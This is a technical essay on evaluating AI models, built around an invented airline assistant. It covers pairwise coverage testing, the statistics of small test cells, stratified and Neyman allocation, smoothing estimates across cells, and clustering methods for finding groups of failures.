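In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used six datasets to compare training data with two groups of examples, those classified correctly and those classified incorrectly. They measured set-difference coverage, here the share of combinations in the training data that are missing from each group. It differed between the groups in almost every case, though its usefulness varied by dataset. Group size may explain part of the difference. A good classifier makes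 few errors, so the incorrect group is small and will lack more combinations whatever it contains. The one case with almost no difference was a classifier with 48% accuracy, whose two groups were nearly the same size.

### The evidence from software faults

Testing only pairs or triples makes sense if failures rarely depend on more than a few factors at once, a pattern the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the interaction rule. NIST research from 1999 to 2004 established that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, according to the agency's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*.

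Kuhn and colleagues' 2004 paper brings most of that research together. They count how many conditions are necessary to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two, and a test set with every pair would catch it. Their evidence came from several kinds of software:

- In a study of medical device recalls, testing every pair could have detected 97% of the reported flaws. The most complex needed four conditions.
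- In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- For a large NASA data system, they analyzed 329 error reports themselves and found a similar pattern.

Testing every pair wasn't always enough. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, it found over 80% of two classes of planning bugs but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

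The evidence for the rule is also limited. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions are probably harder to reproduce and describe, so they could well be more common among the other 233. An early NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the evidence "certainly not conclusive" and noted that one of its six studies used errors that researchers had planted.

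Still, the approach works for ordinary software. Qin and colleagues examined 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects. NIST cites several studies in which covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. It warns, however, that this result is not guaranteed.

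### Why learned models may differ

Kuhn and colleagues wrote that testing all combinations of n factors is as good as exhaustive testing if every fault can be triggered by n or fewer factors, each variable has a small set of values, and behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. They added that testers can never know the right n in advance.

A fault in ordinary software is usually in a particular piece of code. In NIST's example, the software fails when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, so any test that meets both conditions triggers the failure, whatever else the test contains. A language model has no particular line of code that handles misspelt Swahili, and the result may depend on which words the customer misspelt.

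For variables with many possible values, Kuhn and colleagues divide the values into classes and assume that if the software works for one member of a class, it works for the others. This may be reasonable for temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees, but it is much less reasonable for "a refund claim in Spanish", a class that includes both a customer whose flight the airline cancelled and one claiming for a child. Cody and colleagues add that many models' outputs vary between runs, so testing a combination once may not be enough. They also note that the inputs in use may differ from those in testing.

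Conversations are also sequences of events, so a customer who changes their mind in the fourth message is more like the cases Kuhn and colleagues excluded than like a microwave setting.

Another objection, which Cody and Freeman summarize from earlier criticism, is that most possible combinations of a model's inputs or internal activations are not natural, so high coverage of them may be weak evidence about performance in use. This objection applies more strongly to counting combinations of pixels or neurons than to the travel matrix, where the testers chose meaningful values and removed the impossible ones.

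Covering arrays may still be useful for testing learned models. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) used them to choose settings for simulated driving tests and combined them with a search for scenarios in which the vehicle violated its requirements. Measuring how many failures an array misses requires a system that somebody has tested on every combination.

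### All 400 combinations

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. It took 1,500 questions from three existing datasets and damaged the image, the text or both. The image damage was blur, noise, JPEG compression, or a change in brightness or contrast. The text damage was typos, neighbouring-key slips, character mix-ups like those made by text-scanning software, changes to spacing and punctuation, and random capitals. Each type of damage had four strengths.

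This gives 20 damaged versions of each image and 20 of each question, which makes 40 single tests and 20 × 20 = 400 joint tests. Counting the undamaged original, each question has 441 versions. Four models answered all of them, giving 2,646,000 responses. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" with a slightly blurred image and with a mildly garbled question, but answered "Brown" when it got both.

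Wan and Wang then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in its original form and in all 40 single tests.

| Model | Questions that passed | Share that failed some joint test | Share of joint tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

The last two columns can both be true because each question has 400 chances to fail. If Qwen2.5-VL's failures had been scattered at random, about 87% of its questions would have failed at least once (1 − 0.99486⁴⁰⁰). Only 28.7% did, because the failures were concentrated in certain questions, which failed about seven times each on average. An average over all the joint tests hides these vulnerable questions.

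Testing only at full strength misses some failures. In 25 of the joint tests, both the image damage and the text edit are at full strength. Among the questions on which the model also passed all 25, Qwen2.5-VL still failed some other joint test on 14.1% and Qwen3-VL on 11.4%. One reason is that Wan and Wang generated each strength separately. A stronger typo setting can change different words, so a model that passes it may still fail the weaker version.

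### How well the pairwise arrays did

Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 joint tests for each question. Their covering arrays used four dimensions: the type and strength of the image damage, and the type and strength of the text edit. Twenty-five tests are the minimum for covering every pair. Wan and Wang averaged the results over 64 arrays. The alternatives were random selection, testing the strongest damage first, and an order learned from the other three models' failures on different images. The table gives the share of affected questions that each method found.

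| Model | Random | Pairwise arrays | Strongest first | Learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 45.7% | 51.3% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| LLaVA | 40.3% | 55.4% | 67.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.2% | 52.7% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43.7% | 57.1% | 67.7% | 80.2% |

The arrays beat random selection for all four models, so covering pairs helped. But testing the strongest damage first beat even the best of the 64 arrays for every model, and it requires no more information than the arrays do.

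The arrays miss failures for the same reason the 20 travel cases did. An array tests blur with scanning errors at only one of the 16 combinations of strengths. A combination such as "blur at strength 1 with scanning errors at strength 2" specifies four values, and 25 tests cover only 25 of the 400 such combinations.

Wan and Wang note that the guarantee depends on how testers divide the input. If testers treat "blur at strength 1" as a single value, there are two dimensions with 20 values each, and covering every pair takes all 400 tests. The same failure then involves two factors instead of four. The interaction rule therefore depends partly on how people describe inputs, and it isn't obvious how to apply a rule that worked for software settings to text and images.

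The learned order was the best method overall, although its advantage over strongest-first was inconclusive for BLIP-2. Learning the order first required 327,000 to 420,000 model calls to collect the other models' results, whereas screening and testing a new model on 300 questions took about 10,000 to 13,000. The method makes sense for a team that already has complete results for older models and expects to replace those models, but a team testing its first assistant has no earlier results to learn an order from.

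### How far to trust these figures

The failures look real. When Wan and Wang re-ran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passes became failures. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a single grading mistake would matter most, and judged 57 (80%) valid.

The percentages are harder to generalize. The models are open and small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may fail less often or in different places. The damage is synthetic, and nobody measured how often real users send a blurred photograph with a mistyped question. Such a request would also contain one combination, not 400, so 28.7% is not the chance that it will fail.

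"Affected" also covers only the types of image damage and text edit in this particular library. With three types of each instead of five, the share of affected questions fell to an average of 16.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15.1% for Qwen3-VL. A larger library would probably find more. Similarly, the learned order found about 80% of the Qwen questions that fail somewhere in the library. Wan and Wang can't count questions that fail only under conditions outside it, such as a photograph taken upside down.

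### What one pass establishes

If the travel assistant passes all 20 cases, it has handled every pair of values at least once. For software that meets Kuhn and colleagues' assumptions, this rules out every fault that one or two factors trigger. For a language model, it rules out only pairs that fail every time. If the assistant fails 20% of Swahili messages, whatever else they contain, it will still pass all five Swahili cases about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). To measure a failure rate, testers need repeated items in each cell.

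A failed case is also hard to interpret. Suppose the only failure is the refund claim in Spanish from an occasional customer who leaves out a detail. The case contains four values, six pairs, four triples and one full combination, so there are 15 possible explanations. With ordinary software, testers could rule out every combination that appears in a passing case. That would leave seven explanations, all involving refunds, and a few more tests could tell them apart. With a language model, testers can't safely rule any out, because a combination that passed once might fail next time. The particular wording of the Spanish message might also be the cause.

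A covering array is still a good way to choose a small first set of items, since it guarantees that no pair is missing by accident. But covering every pair is weak evidence that the assistant is reliable, and "100% pairwise coverage" overstates it. It would be more accurate for the testers to report that they covered all 83 pairs, 67 of the 201 triples and 20 of the 180 cells, mostly with one item for each pair of request type and language, and that every customer in the dataset kept to their original request.

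## How many items each cell needs

Suppose the testers of the travel assistant are limited to 1,000 items and spread them evenly over the 180 cells, so each cell gets five or six. A bad assistant could get a perfect score on five items. If its failure rate is p, it passes five independent items with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is still 5% when p is 45%. With zero failures in five items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 45%.

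### What a small cell can show

A 95% confidence interval is the range of failure rates reasonably compatible with a result. The exact method for a proportion includes a rate if, at that rate, the chance of at least as many failures as observed and the chance of at most as many are both at least 2.5%.

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
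| 3 of 30 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| 25 of 250 | 10% | 7% to 14% |

(The first interval ends at 52% rather than 45% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side.)

The usual shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is the observed failure rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n items. This is unreliable in small cells. If a cell has no observed failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval includes only a failure rate of zero. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, found a similar problem when they compared ways to calculate intervals for groups of hospital patients. Intervals that relied on each group's own data to estimate the variance missed the true value too often, while intervals that pooled the variance estimates from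 all the groups were well calibrated.

The shortcut is good enough for planning. If the testers expect a failure rate of about 10% and want to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, they need 139 items per cell (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05², rounded up), or 25,020 in total. Even a margin of 10 points would take 35 items per cell, or 6,300 in total.

Testers rarely need a separate failure rate for every cell, so it makes more sense to decide which slices to report and then work out how many items each cell needs. A balanced set of 1,000 items, for example, contains 250 in Swahili, 200 refund claims and 50 Swahili refund claims. Comparing slices often takes more items than people expect. If the assistant's true failure rate is 5% in English and 10% in Swahili, a test with 250 items in each language would find a statistically significant difference only about 57% of the time. Raising that to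 80% takes about 430 items in each.

All these calculations assume independent items, so three paraphrases of the same cancelled flight don't count as three items. Running the assistant ten times on one item is also no substitute for ten items, because the results describe only that item. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, note that a benchmark usually has a single hand-written phrasing of each question, although a model's answer can change with the phrasing.

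Treating related items as independent can change a conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the errors of five speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 people. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found evidence of an interaction between race and gender (an effect of the combination beyond the two separate effects), with p-values below 0.001. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, they found no evidence of the interaction. For the travel assistant, the equivalent of a speaker might be a customer, a template or an underlying situation.

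### False alarms across 180 cells

Suppose the assistant fails exactly 10% of the time in every cell. With five or six items per cell, about 100 cells will have a perfect score by chance. About 18 will have two or more failures, an observed failure rate of at least 33%. Someone who colors the worst cells red will see what looks like a pattern, and can probably think of an explanation for it.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 180 cells, each cell has to meet a threshold of 0.05/180, or 0.028%. At the 10% base rate, the chance of four or more failures in five items is 0.046%, which is above the threshold, so the assistant has to fail all five items in a cell before the cell is flagged. If the assistant's true failure rate in a cell is 60%, that happens only 8% of the time, so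 the test would miss the problem the other 92%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Testers calculate a p-value for each cell, which is the chance of a result at least that bad if the cell were ordinary, and rank the cells from the smallest p-value up. They find the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/180, then flag the first k cells. But a cell with three failures in five items would still be flagged only if at least 31 cells had results that unlikely, so cells need more than five items whichever correction testers use.

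The testers have two better options. They can choose a few comparisons in advance, such as the four languages and the five request types, in which case the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/9, or 0.56%, and each slice has at least 200 items. Or they can treat the 18 bad cells as possible failures and write 30 new items for each, 540 in total. They should leave the original items out of this second test. They picked those cells because of their bad results on the original items, so including those results would make the cells look worse than they are.

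### From cells to an average for real use

A part of the population that testers sample separately is called a stratum, and a cell or a group of cells can serve as one. To estimate the failure rate in real use, the testers weight each stratum by its share of real use:

overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W_Hp_H,

where W_h is the share of stratum h, p_h is its failure rate in the sample, and the shares add up to 1.

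Take another set of invented numbers.

| Stratum | Share of use | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings and baggage questions | 70% | 2% |
| Moves and cancellations | 20% | 10% |
| Refund claims | 10% | 40% |

The failure rate in use is 0.70 × 2 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 40 = 7.4%. A dataset with equal numbers from each stratum has an unweighted average of (2 + 10 + 40)/3 = 17.3%, because refund claims make up a third of the dataset but only a tenth of the traffic. Adding more items will only make the estimate of 17.3% more precise.

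Jo and Wilson argue more generally that a plain average treats all questions as equally informative and defines capability as average performance on whatever distribution the questions came from.

The shares usually come from a random sample of real conversations that people have labelled by stratum. If refund claims are really 15% of use and bookings 65%, the true rate is 9.3%, and nothing in the evaluation would show the error. Reweighting corrects only the mix of strata, so if the refund claims in the dataset are harder than real ones, the weighted average is still too high. A stratum with no items has no failure rate to weight, so the testers must merge it with another or say that the average excludes it.

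### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

The weighted average is correct for any division of the items between strata, provided that each stratum has some and that they are a random sample of it. The division does affect the precision. The standard error of the weighted average is

√( Σ W_h²S_h² / n_h ),

where n_h is the number of items in stratum h and S_h is the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail results, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is highest at a failure rate of 50% and falls toward zero as results become predictable. (This version ignores a small correction for sampling a large part of a finite pool.)

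Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of items, and proportional allocation gives each stratum items in proportion to its share of use. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the number of items n_h proportional to W_hS_h, the stratum's share of use times its standard deviation. Here the products are 0.70 × 0.14 = 0.098, 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060 and 0.10 × 0.49 = 0.049. Dividing 600 items in those proportions gives about 284, 174 and 142.

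| | Equal | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings and baggage | 200 | 420 | 284 |
| Moves and cancellations | 200 | 120 | 174 |
| Refund claims | 200 | 60 | 142 |
| Standard error of the weighted average | 0.88 points | 0.96 points | 0.85 points |
| Standard error for refund claims alone | 3.5 points | 6.3 points | 4.1 points |

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) helps explain why this works. Adding one item to a stratum reduces the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) by W_h²S_h²/[n_h(n_h + 1)]. Under proportional allocation, the next refund claim would reduce the variance about twelve times as much as the next booking, so the testers should write more refund claims. Always adding the next item where it reduces the variance most gives the best allocation for any total number of items.

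The gains from Neyman allocation are modest here. To match its precision with 600 items, proportional allocation would need about 780 items and equal allocation about 656. Equal allocation does well only because the smallest stratum has the highest failure rate. If bookings failed 40% of the time and refund claims 2%, equal allocation would have a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for proportional allocation and 1.7 for Neyman. If the testers want an average and know nothing about the failure rates, proportional allocation is safer, because it does at least as well as a simple random draw when the strata are large.

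Morikawa and colleagues note that if the cost of an item, c_h, also differs between strata, the best allocation is proportional to W_hS_h/√c_h. If Swahili items cost four times as much because a specialist has to check them, the rule halves their number relative to the others.

The best allocation for estimating an average can leave a small slice with too few items. Suppose we split customers stranded abroad off from the first stratum, and that they account for 1% of conversations and the assistant fails them 10% of the time. Neyman allocation gives them about 9 of the 600 items. Even if the assistant passed all nine, its failure rate for these customers could be as high as 28%. That allocation still suits the average, which is hardly affected by an error about 1% of conversations, but the airline may care a great deal about those customers.

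Morikawa and colleagues warn about this and recommend minimum quotas for each stratum. Reserving 100 items for stranded customers and dividing the other 500 by Neyman's rule reduces the standard error for that slice from 10 points to 3. The standard error of the overall average rises only from 0.85 to 0.92 points, which seems an acceptable trade.

### Allocating before the failure rates are known

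Neyman allocation requires each cell's standard deviation, which depends on the failure rate that the testers want to measure. They can estimate it roughly from another model's behavior, run a small pilot, or update their estimates as results come in.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used a smaller model, the surrogate, to guess where the target model's results would vary. The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which it always gives the same answer form one stratum, and the rest form four strata according to how much its answers differ in meaning. The number of labels for each stratum is then proportional to

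N_h × (√(a_h(1 − a_h)) + 0.75),

where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and a_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. The 0.75 makes the method cautious. The square root never exceeds 0.5, so no stratum can have more than 5/3 the sampling rate of another.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three language benchmarks and one with images, using Qwen and GPT-5.4 models, and repeated the sampling 3,000 times in each setting. With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true score) was up to 28% lower than that of uniform random sampling. For the same precision it needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels, or 22.9% on average. On one benchmark, they compared several allocation rules over the same strata:

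| Allocation | Mean squared error relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Surrogate-based | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The surrogate-based rule came close to the ideal one, but the differences between the best rows are small. At a budget of 100 labels, the surrogate-based rule beat the ideal one, which suggests that the simulation has errors of a few points. The square-root rule used the surrogate only to form the strata, not to divide the labels between them, and still got about two thirds of the improvement over proportional allocation.

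The benchmarks also had answers that software could extract and compare. Liu and colleagues say that open-ended generation remains difficult, and the travel assistant's conversations are open-ended. An airline could use the previous version of its assistant as a surrogate if the same requests are difficult for both versions.

TS-Neyman starts with a few items from each stratum and then adds one item at a time. Before each addition, it randomly draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a distribution that is wide when the stratum has few items and narrower when it has many. It then samples the stratum where another item would help most according to those draws. A stratum that showed little variance on its first two items will therefore sometimes draw a high variance and be sampled again.

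Morikawa and colleagues compared it with an oracle (Neyman allocation with the true variances) in simulations with five strata and failure rates from 2% to 35%. They also replayed the errors of a real classifier of online comments, with strata based on the classifier's confidence. The table gives the range of mean squared error, scaled so that the oracle's error is 1, over budgets of 100 to 2,000 items.

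| Method | Simulated failures | Comment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then one fixed allocation | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Always sample where estimated gain is highest | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

On the real data, TS-Neyman beat equal allocation by 7–14%. The poor results of the two simpler methods are more striking, because most people would try those methods first. Both use variance estimates from a tiny pilot without adjusting for their uncertainty. In a stratum with a 2% failure rate, two pilot items will both pass 96% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, so the method stops sampling that stratum, even if it makes up half the population. In separate simulations with continuous scores instead of pass-or-fail results, five pilot items per stratum were enough for the greedy method to nearly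 match the oracle.

A bigger pilot helps less than one might hope when failures are rare. In the travel example, ten pilot bookings would show no failures 82% of the time. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, found the same weakness when deciding how many times to repeat each benchmark task if a model's answers vary between runs. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, allocating runs by plain pilot estimates reduced the variance by only 5.7–8.5% relative to equal repetition, even with settings tuned in hindsight. Their own method estimates each task's variance partly from the other tasks, so a task that passes every pilot run never gets an estimated variance of zero. It reduced the variance by 12.8% with an average of 8 runs per task and by 33.6% with 64. Filling cells isn't quite the same problem, but estimating each cell's variance partly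 from the other cells should help there too.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, provide the strongest evidence that pilots can make things worse. They replayed human judgments of 19 question-answering systems, in which people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers. They used an automatic scorer's ratings of all the answers to form ten strata. Their baseline was proportional allocation with 250 human labels.

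They first allocated labels according to the variance that the automatic scores implied, without a pilot. This reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores implied almost no variance in a stratum where people approved only 77% of the answers, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five.

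They then used a fifth of the labels for a pilot and set the remaining quotas from its results. With the same pilot labels and averaging method, these learned quotas did worse than the score-based ones for all 19 systems. The learned quotas still beat proportional allocation for 14 systems. But in eight comparisons on human preference data, they never beat it, and their error was up to 60% higher.

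The learned quotas also made the reported uncertainty unreliable. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 75–91% of the time, depending on the system. This is partly because a stratum whose pilot results happen to vary little gets few further labels, so those unrepresentative results keep a large weight in its average. Setting each quota halfway between the learned and score-based ones gave a lower error than the score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of the eight preference comparisons. The intervals from these halfway quotas still fell short of 95%, containing the true value 88–94% of the time.

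Forming strata reduced error more reliably than adjusting the quotas did. Without the score-based strata, the mean squared error was higher for every system and every preference comparison. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for image classifiers. Stratified sampling reduced the labels needed by about 90% on one dataset, 80% on another and not at all on a third, and Neyman allocation only sometimes improved on proportional allocation. Those strata grouped images by how likely the model was to be right. Cells that testers chose for their meaning, such as language, may separate easy items from hard ones less well.

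For the travel assistant, the testers can sensibly allocate items proportionally, with a minimum for every slice they intend to report. They can move some items toward slices that failed often in earlier versions, but they shouldn't remove items from a slice just because it passed a few tests.

### Borrowing from related cells

Some intersections will stay small whatever the testers do. Herlihy and colleagues drew an evaluation set of 5,000 hospital admissions from records of diabetes patients and divided it by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators usually drop such groups or merge them into "other".

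Structured regression estimates failure rates for cells with few items by using data from related groups. In the travel matrix, the cell for misspelt Swahili refund claims from first-time customers has only five or six items. But the whole dataset has 250 Swahili items, 200 refund claims, about 333 items from first-time customers, and about 333 with misspelt messages. If Swahili adds 6 percentage points to a base failure rate of 10%, refund claims add 4 and misspelling adds 3, the additive prediction for that cell is 23%.

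The full model contains one term for each value of each dimension, one for each cell, and optional terms for other explanations, such as message length. It fits the observed rates, gives less weight to cells with few items, and adds a penalty for every term it uses. The estimates equal the raw cell rates if there is no penalty, and a very large penalty gives every cell the same average. Herlihy and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

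On the hospital data, the estimates were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But two simpler methods that pull each group toward a common average were about as accurate. Structured regression has the advantage of established intervals and can include explanatory variables such as recording length.

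Borrowing makes the estimates better on average by making unusual cells look more normal. In the speech recognition data, it moved the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, Black men and white women, toward the mean. This is a problem if a cell really is unusual. One of the simpler methods, empirical Bayes, estimates a cell's rate as

average + τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) × (cell's observed rate − average),

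where τ is how much true rates typically differ between cells, σ² is the variance of a single result and n is the number of items. Suppose the average is 10%, τ is 5 points and σ² is 0.09. A cell with three failures in five has an observed rate of 60% and an estimate of 16%. That is usually sensible, because about two of the 180 cells would have three or more failures by chance even if every true rate were 10%. But if the assistant really does fail 60% of misspelt Swahili refund claims, the estimate hides a serious fault. With 30 failures in 50 items, the estimate rises to 39%.

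Structured regression can represent such an interaction through the term for the individual cell, but with five items the penalty will probably remove that term. Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether adding interaction terms improves the fit, but these tests also need enough data. For one of their measures, the rate at which the system missed patients who needed follow-up care, the test showed no differences between groups, which they attribute to small samples rather than equal performance. The tests can also give false positives, as when one indicated an interaction between age and race in artificial data where the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses.

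The testers should therefore publish the raw counts next to the smoothed estimates. A large gap between the two in an important cell, such as 60% against 16%, is a good reason to write another 50 items for that cell.

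## Finding groups of failures by clustering

Adding items to every cell will not help the testers find the customers who change their minds, because the matrix has no cell for them. Slice discovery methods search an evaluation's results for groups nobody listed in advance. Each method takes the inputs, the correct answers and the system's answers, and returns groups of items on which the system fails more often than on other items. The items in each group also share something a person can recognise, which researchers call coherence.

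Early methods searched through recorded properties. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that this works only if someone recorded the relevant property. Later methods group items by their content.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the task formally. A model underperforms on a slice if its average score there is lower than elsewhere by more than a chosen margin. A method succeeds if, for every such slice, it returns a group in which the share of items from that slice exceeds a chosen threshold. The group doesn't have to contain most of the slice, so returning twenty items from a slice of two hundred can count as finding it.

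### From conversations to a suspected slice

Suppose the airline has 5,000 real conversations, and somebody has marked each one as a pass or a failure. At the invented rates used earlier, the customer changes their mind in 200 of these conversations, and the assistant fails in 120 of those. It also fails in 144 of the other 4,800. The testers can look for the problem in five steps.

1. They turn each conversation into an embedding, so that conversations with similar meanings have similar vectors.
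2. They cluster the vectors. K-means, a common algorithm, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments settle.
3. They rank the clusters by failure rate and ignore the very small ones.
4. They read the worst clusters, or have a language model read them, and write a description such as "the customer changes the date after the assistant has found a flight".
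5. They collect or write new items that match the description, and check whether the assistant really fails them more often.

The first four steps produce only a hypothesis. Most research on slice discovery concerns those steps, but the fifth determines whether "changes request midway" belongs in the matrix.

### Comparing failures with successes

Clustering only the 264 failures can produce groups that reflect what customers often ask about, rather than where the assistant fails more often. Suppose 106 of the failures, or 40%, form a cluster of refund claims. If 40% of all the conversations are also refund claims, the assistant fails 106 of 2,000 refund claims and 158 of 3,000 other requests. Both failure rates are 5.3%, so refunds are not a failure dimension.

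The general rule is

failure rate in the group / overall failure rate = group's share of failures / group's share of all items.

| Group | Share of failures | Share of conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund claims, if common | 40% | 40% | 5.3% |
| Refund claims, if less common | 40% | 10% | 21% |
| Changes of mind | 45% | 4% | 60% |

The second column alone isn't enough to tell the first two rows apart. Testers who have only a folder of complaints face the same problem, and need a sample of ordinary conversations before they can say what the complaints have in common.

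Some methods compare failures with successes directly. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted one called TextDiff, which gives a language model random samples of failed and successful items and asks it for weaknesses that might explain the difference. LADDER, as *CASPER* (2026) describes it, takes the difference between the average embeddings of correctly classified and misclassified images. It then retrieves sentences whose embeddings align with that difference, and a language model turns them into hypotheses.

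### What counts as similar

A clustering algorithm can only group items whose vectors are close together, so the choice of vectors largely determines which groups it can find. According to *AIA²* (2026), clustering by content ignores how the model behaved, while clustering by the model's predictions groups unrelated inputs together. Researchers have combined content and predictions in several ways.

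Domino uses the embedding of each item z, its correct label y and the model's prediction ŷ. It assumes that each item belongs to one of several hidden groups S. Within a group, the embeddings follow a normal distribution, and the labels and predictions each have fixed probabilities. Domino then looks for the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(S = j) · P(zᵢ | S = j) · P(yᵢ | S = j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | S = j)^γ,

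where i runs over the items and j over the groups. The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions matter compared with the content.

For example, suppose the content of a failed conversation is three times as typical of group A as of group B. The groups are equally large, and the assistant fails 10% of A and 60% of B. Suppose also that the prediction is just "pass" or "fail" and the label is left out. If γ is 0, the conversation is three times as likely to belong to A. If γ is 1, the comparison is 3 × 0.1 against 0.6, so B is twice as likely. If γ is 2, the failure rates are squared, and B is twelve times as likely. A low γ therefore gives coherent groups with ordinary failure rates, while a high γ gives groups full of failures that may have little else in common.

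Domino also generates a description of each group. It uses embeddings from models such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same space. It subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class from the average embedding of the group, then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a method for grouping test items that the model got "wrong for the same reason". InfEmbed looks for that reason in the training data. The influence of a training example on a test item is the estimated change in the model's loss (its error score) on that item if the model were retrained without that example. Two test items are similar if the same training examples influence them in the same way. InfEmbed compresses each test item's influences into a short vector,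 then clusters the vectors with K-means.

If only the model's last layer counts, the similarity of two items comes down to

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (x·x′),

where x is the model's internal representation of an item, y is the correct answer and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Two items therefore end up together if the model represents them alike and errs on them in the same direction. Unlike Domino, the formula has no γ to tune. A variant also lets testers ask directly for groups with, say, more than 50 items and less than 80% accuracy, and keeps splitting clusters until it finds some. However, InfEmbed requires the training data and the model's gradients, which an airline that rents a commercial model won't have. Domino needs only the model's outputs.

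In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) link each item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. They define a group's compactness as the number of links inside it divided by the number of items. A long chain of near neighbours can be compact even if its ends are far apart, whereas K-means would probably split it. Refund claims might form such a chain, running from cancelled flights through missed connections to illness.

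Their method gives each item a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where lᵢ is the model's loss on item i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if item j is among item i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a set share of the dataset. The first term favours errors and the second favours closeness, with λ setting the balance. Because the method needs only a loss for each item, it also works for tasks other than classification. An airline could use a score for each conversation. The method returns one group at a time, so testers remove that group and run it again to find the next.

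### How many planted slices the methods recover

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weak slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore planted some. They started from labelled datasets of faces, everyday objects, chest X-rays and brain recordings, and built 1,235 test settings of three types:

- For rare slices, they made a subclass scarce in the data, between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For correlation slices, they made the target go together with something else, as chest drains go together with collapsed lungs.
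- For noisy-label slices, they gave some of a subclass's items the wrong labels.

They then either trained a model on the altered data or simulated one. Simulated models make it easier to evaluate a method because their errors outside the planted slice are random. A trained model may also be weak on slices that nobody planted, so a method that misses the planted slice may have found another real weakness.

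Each planted slice was built around a recognisable concept, but Domino found only 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In natural images, its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. A crude baseline that sorts items by correct label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering on correlation slices in natural images.

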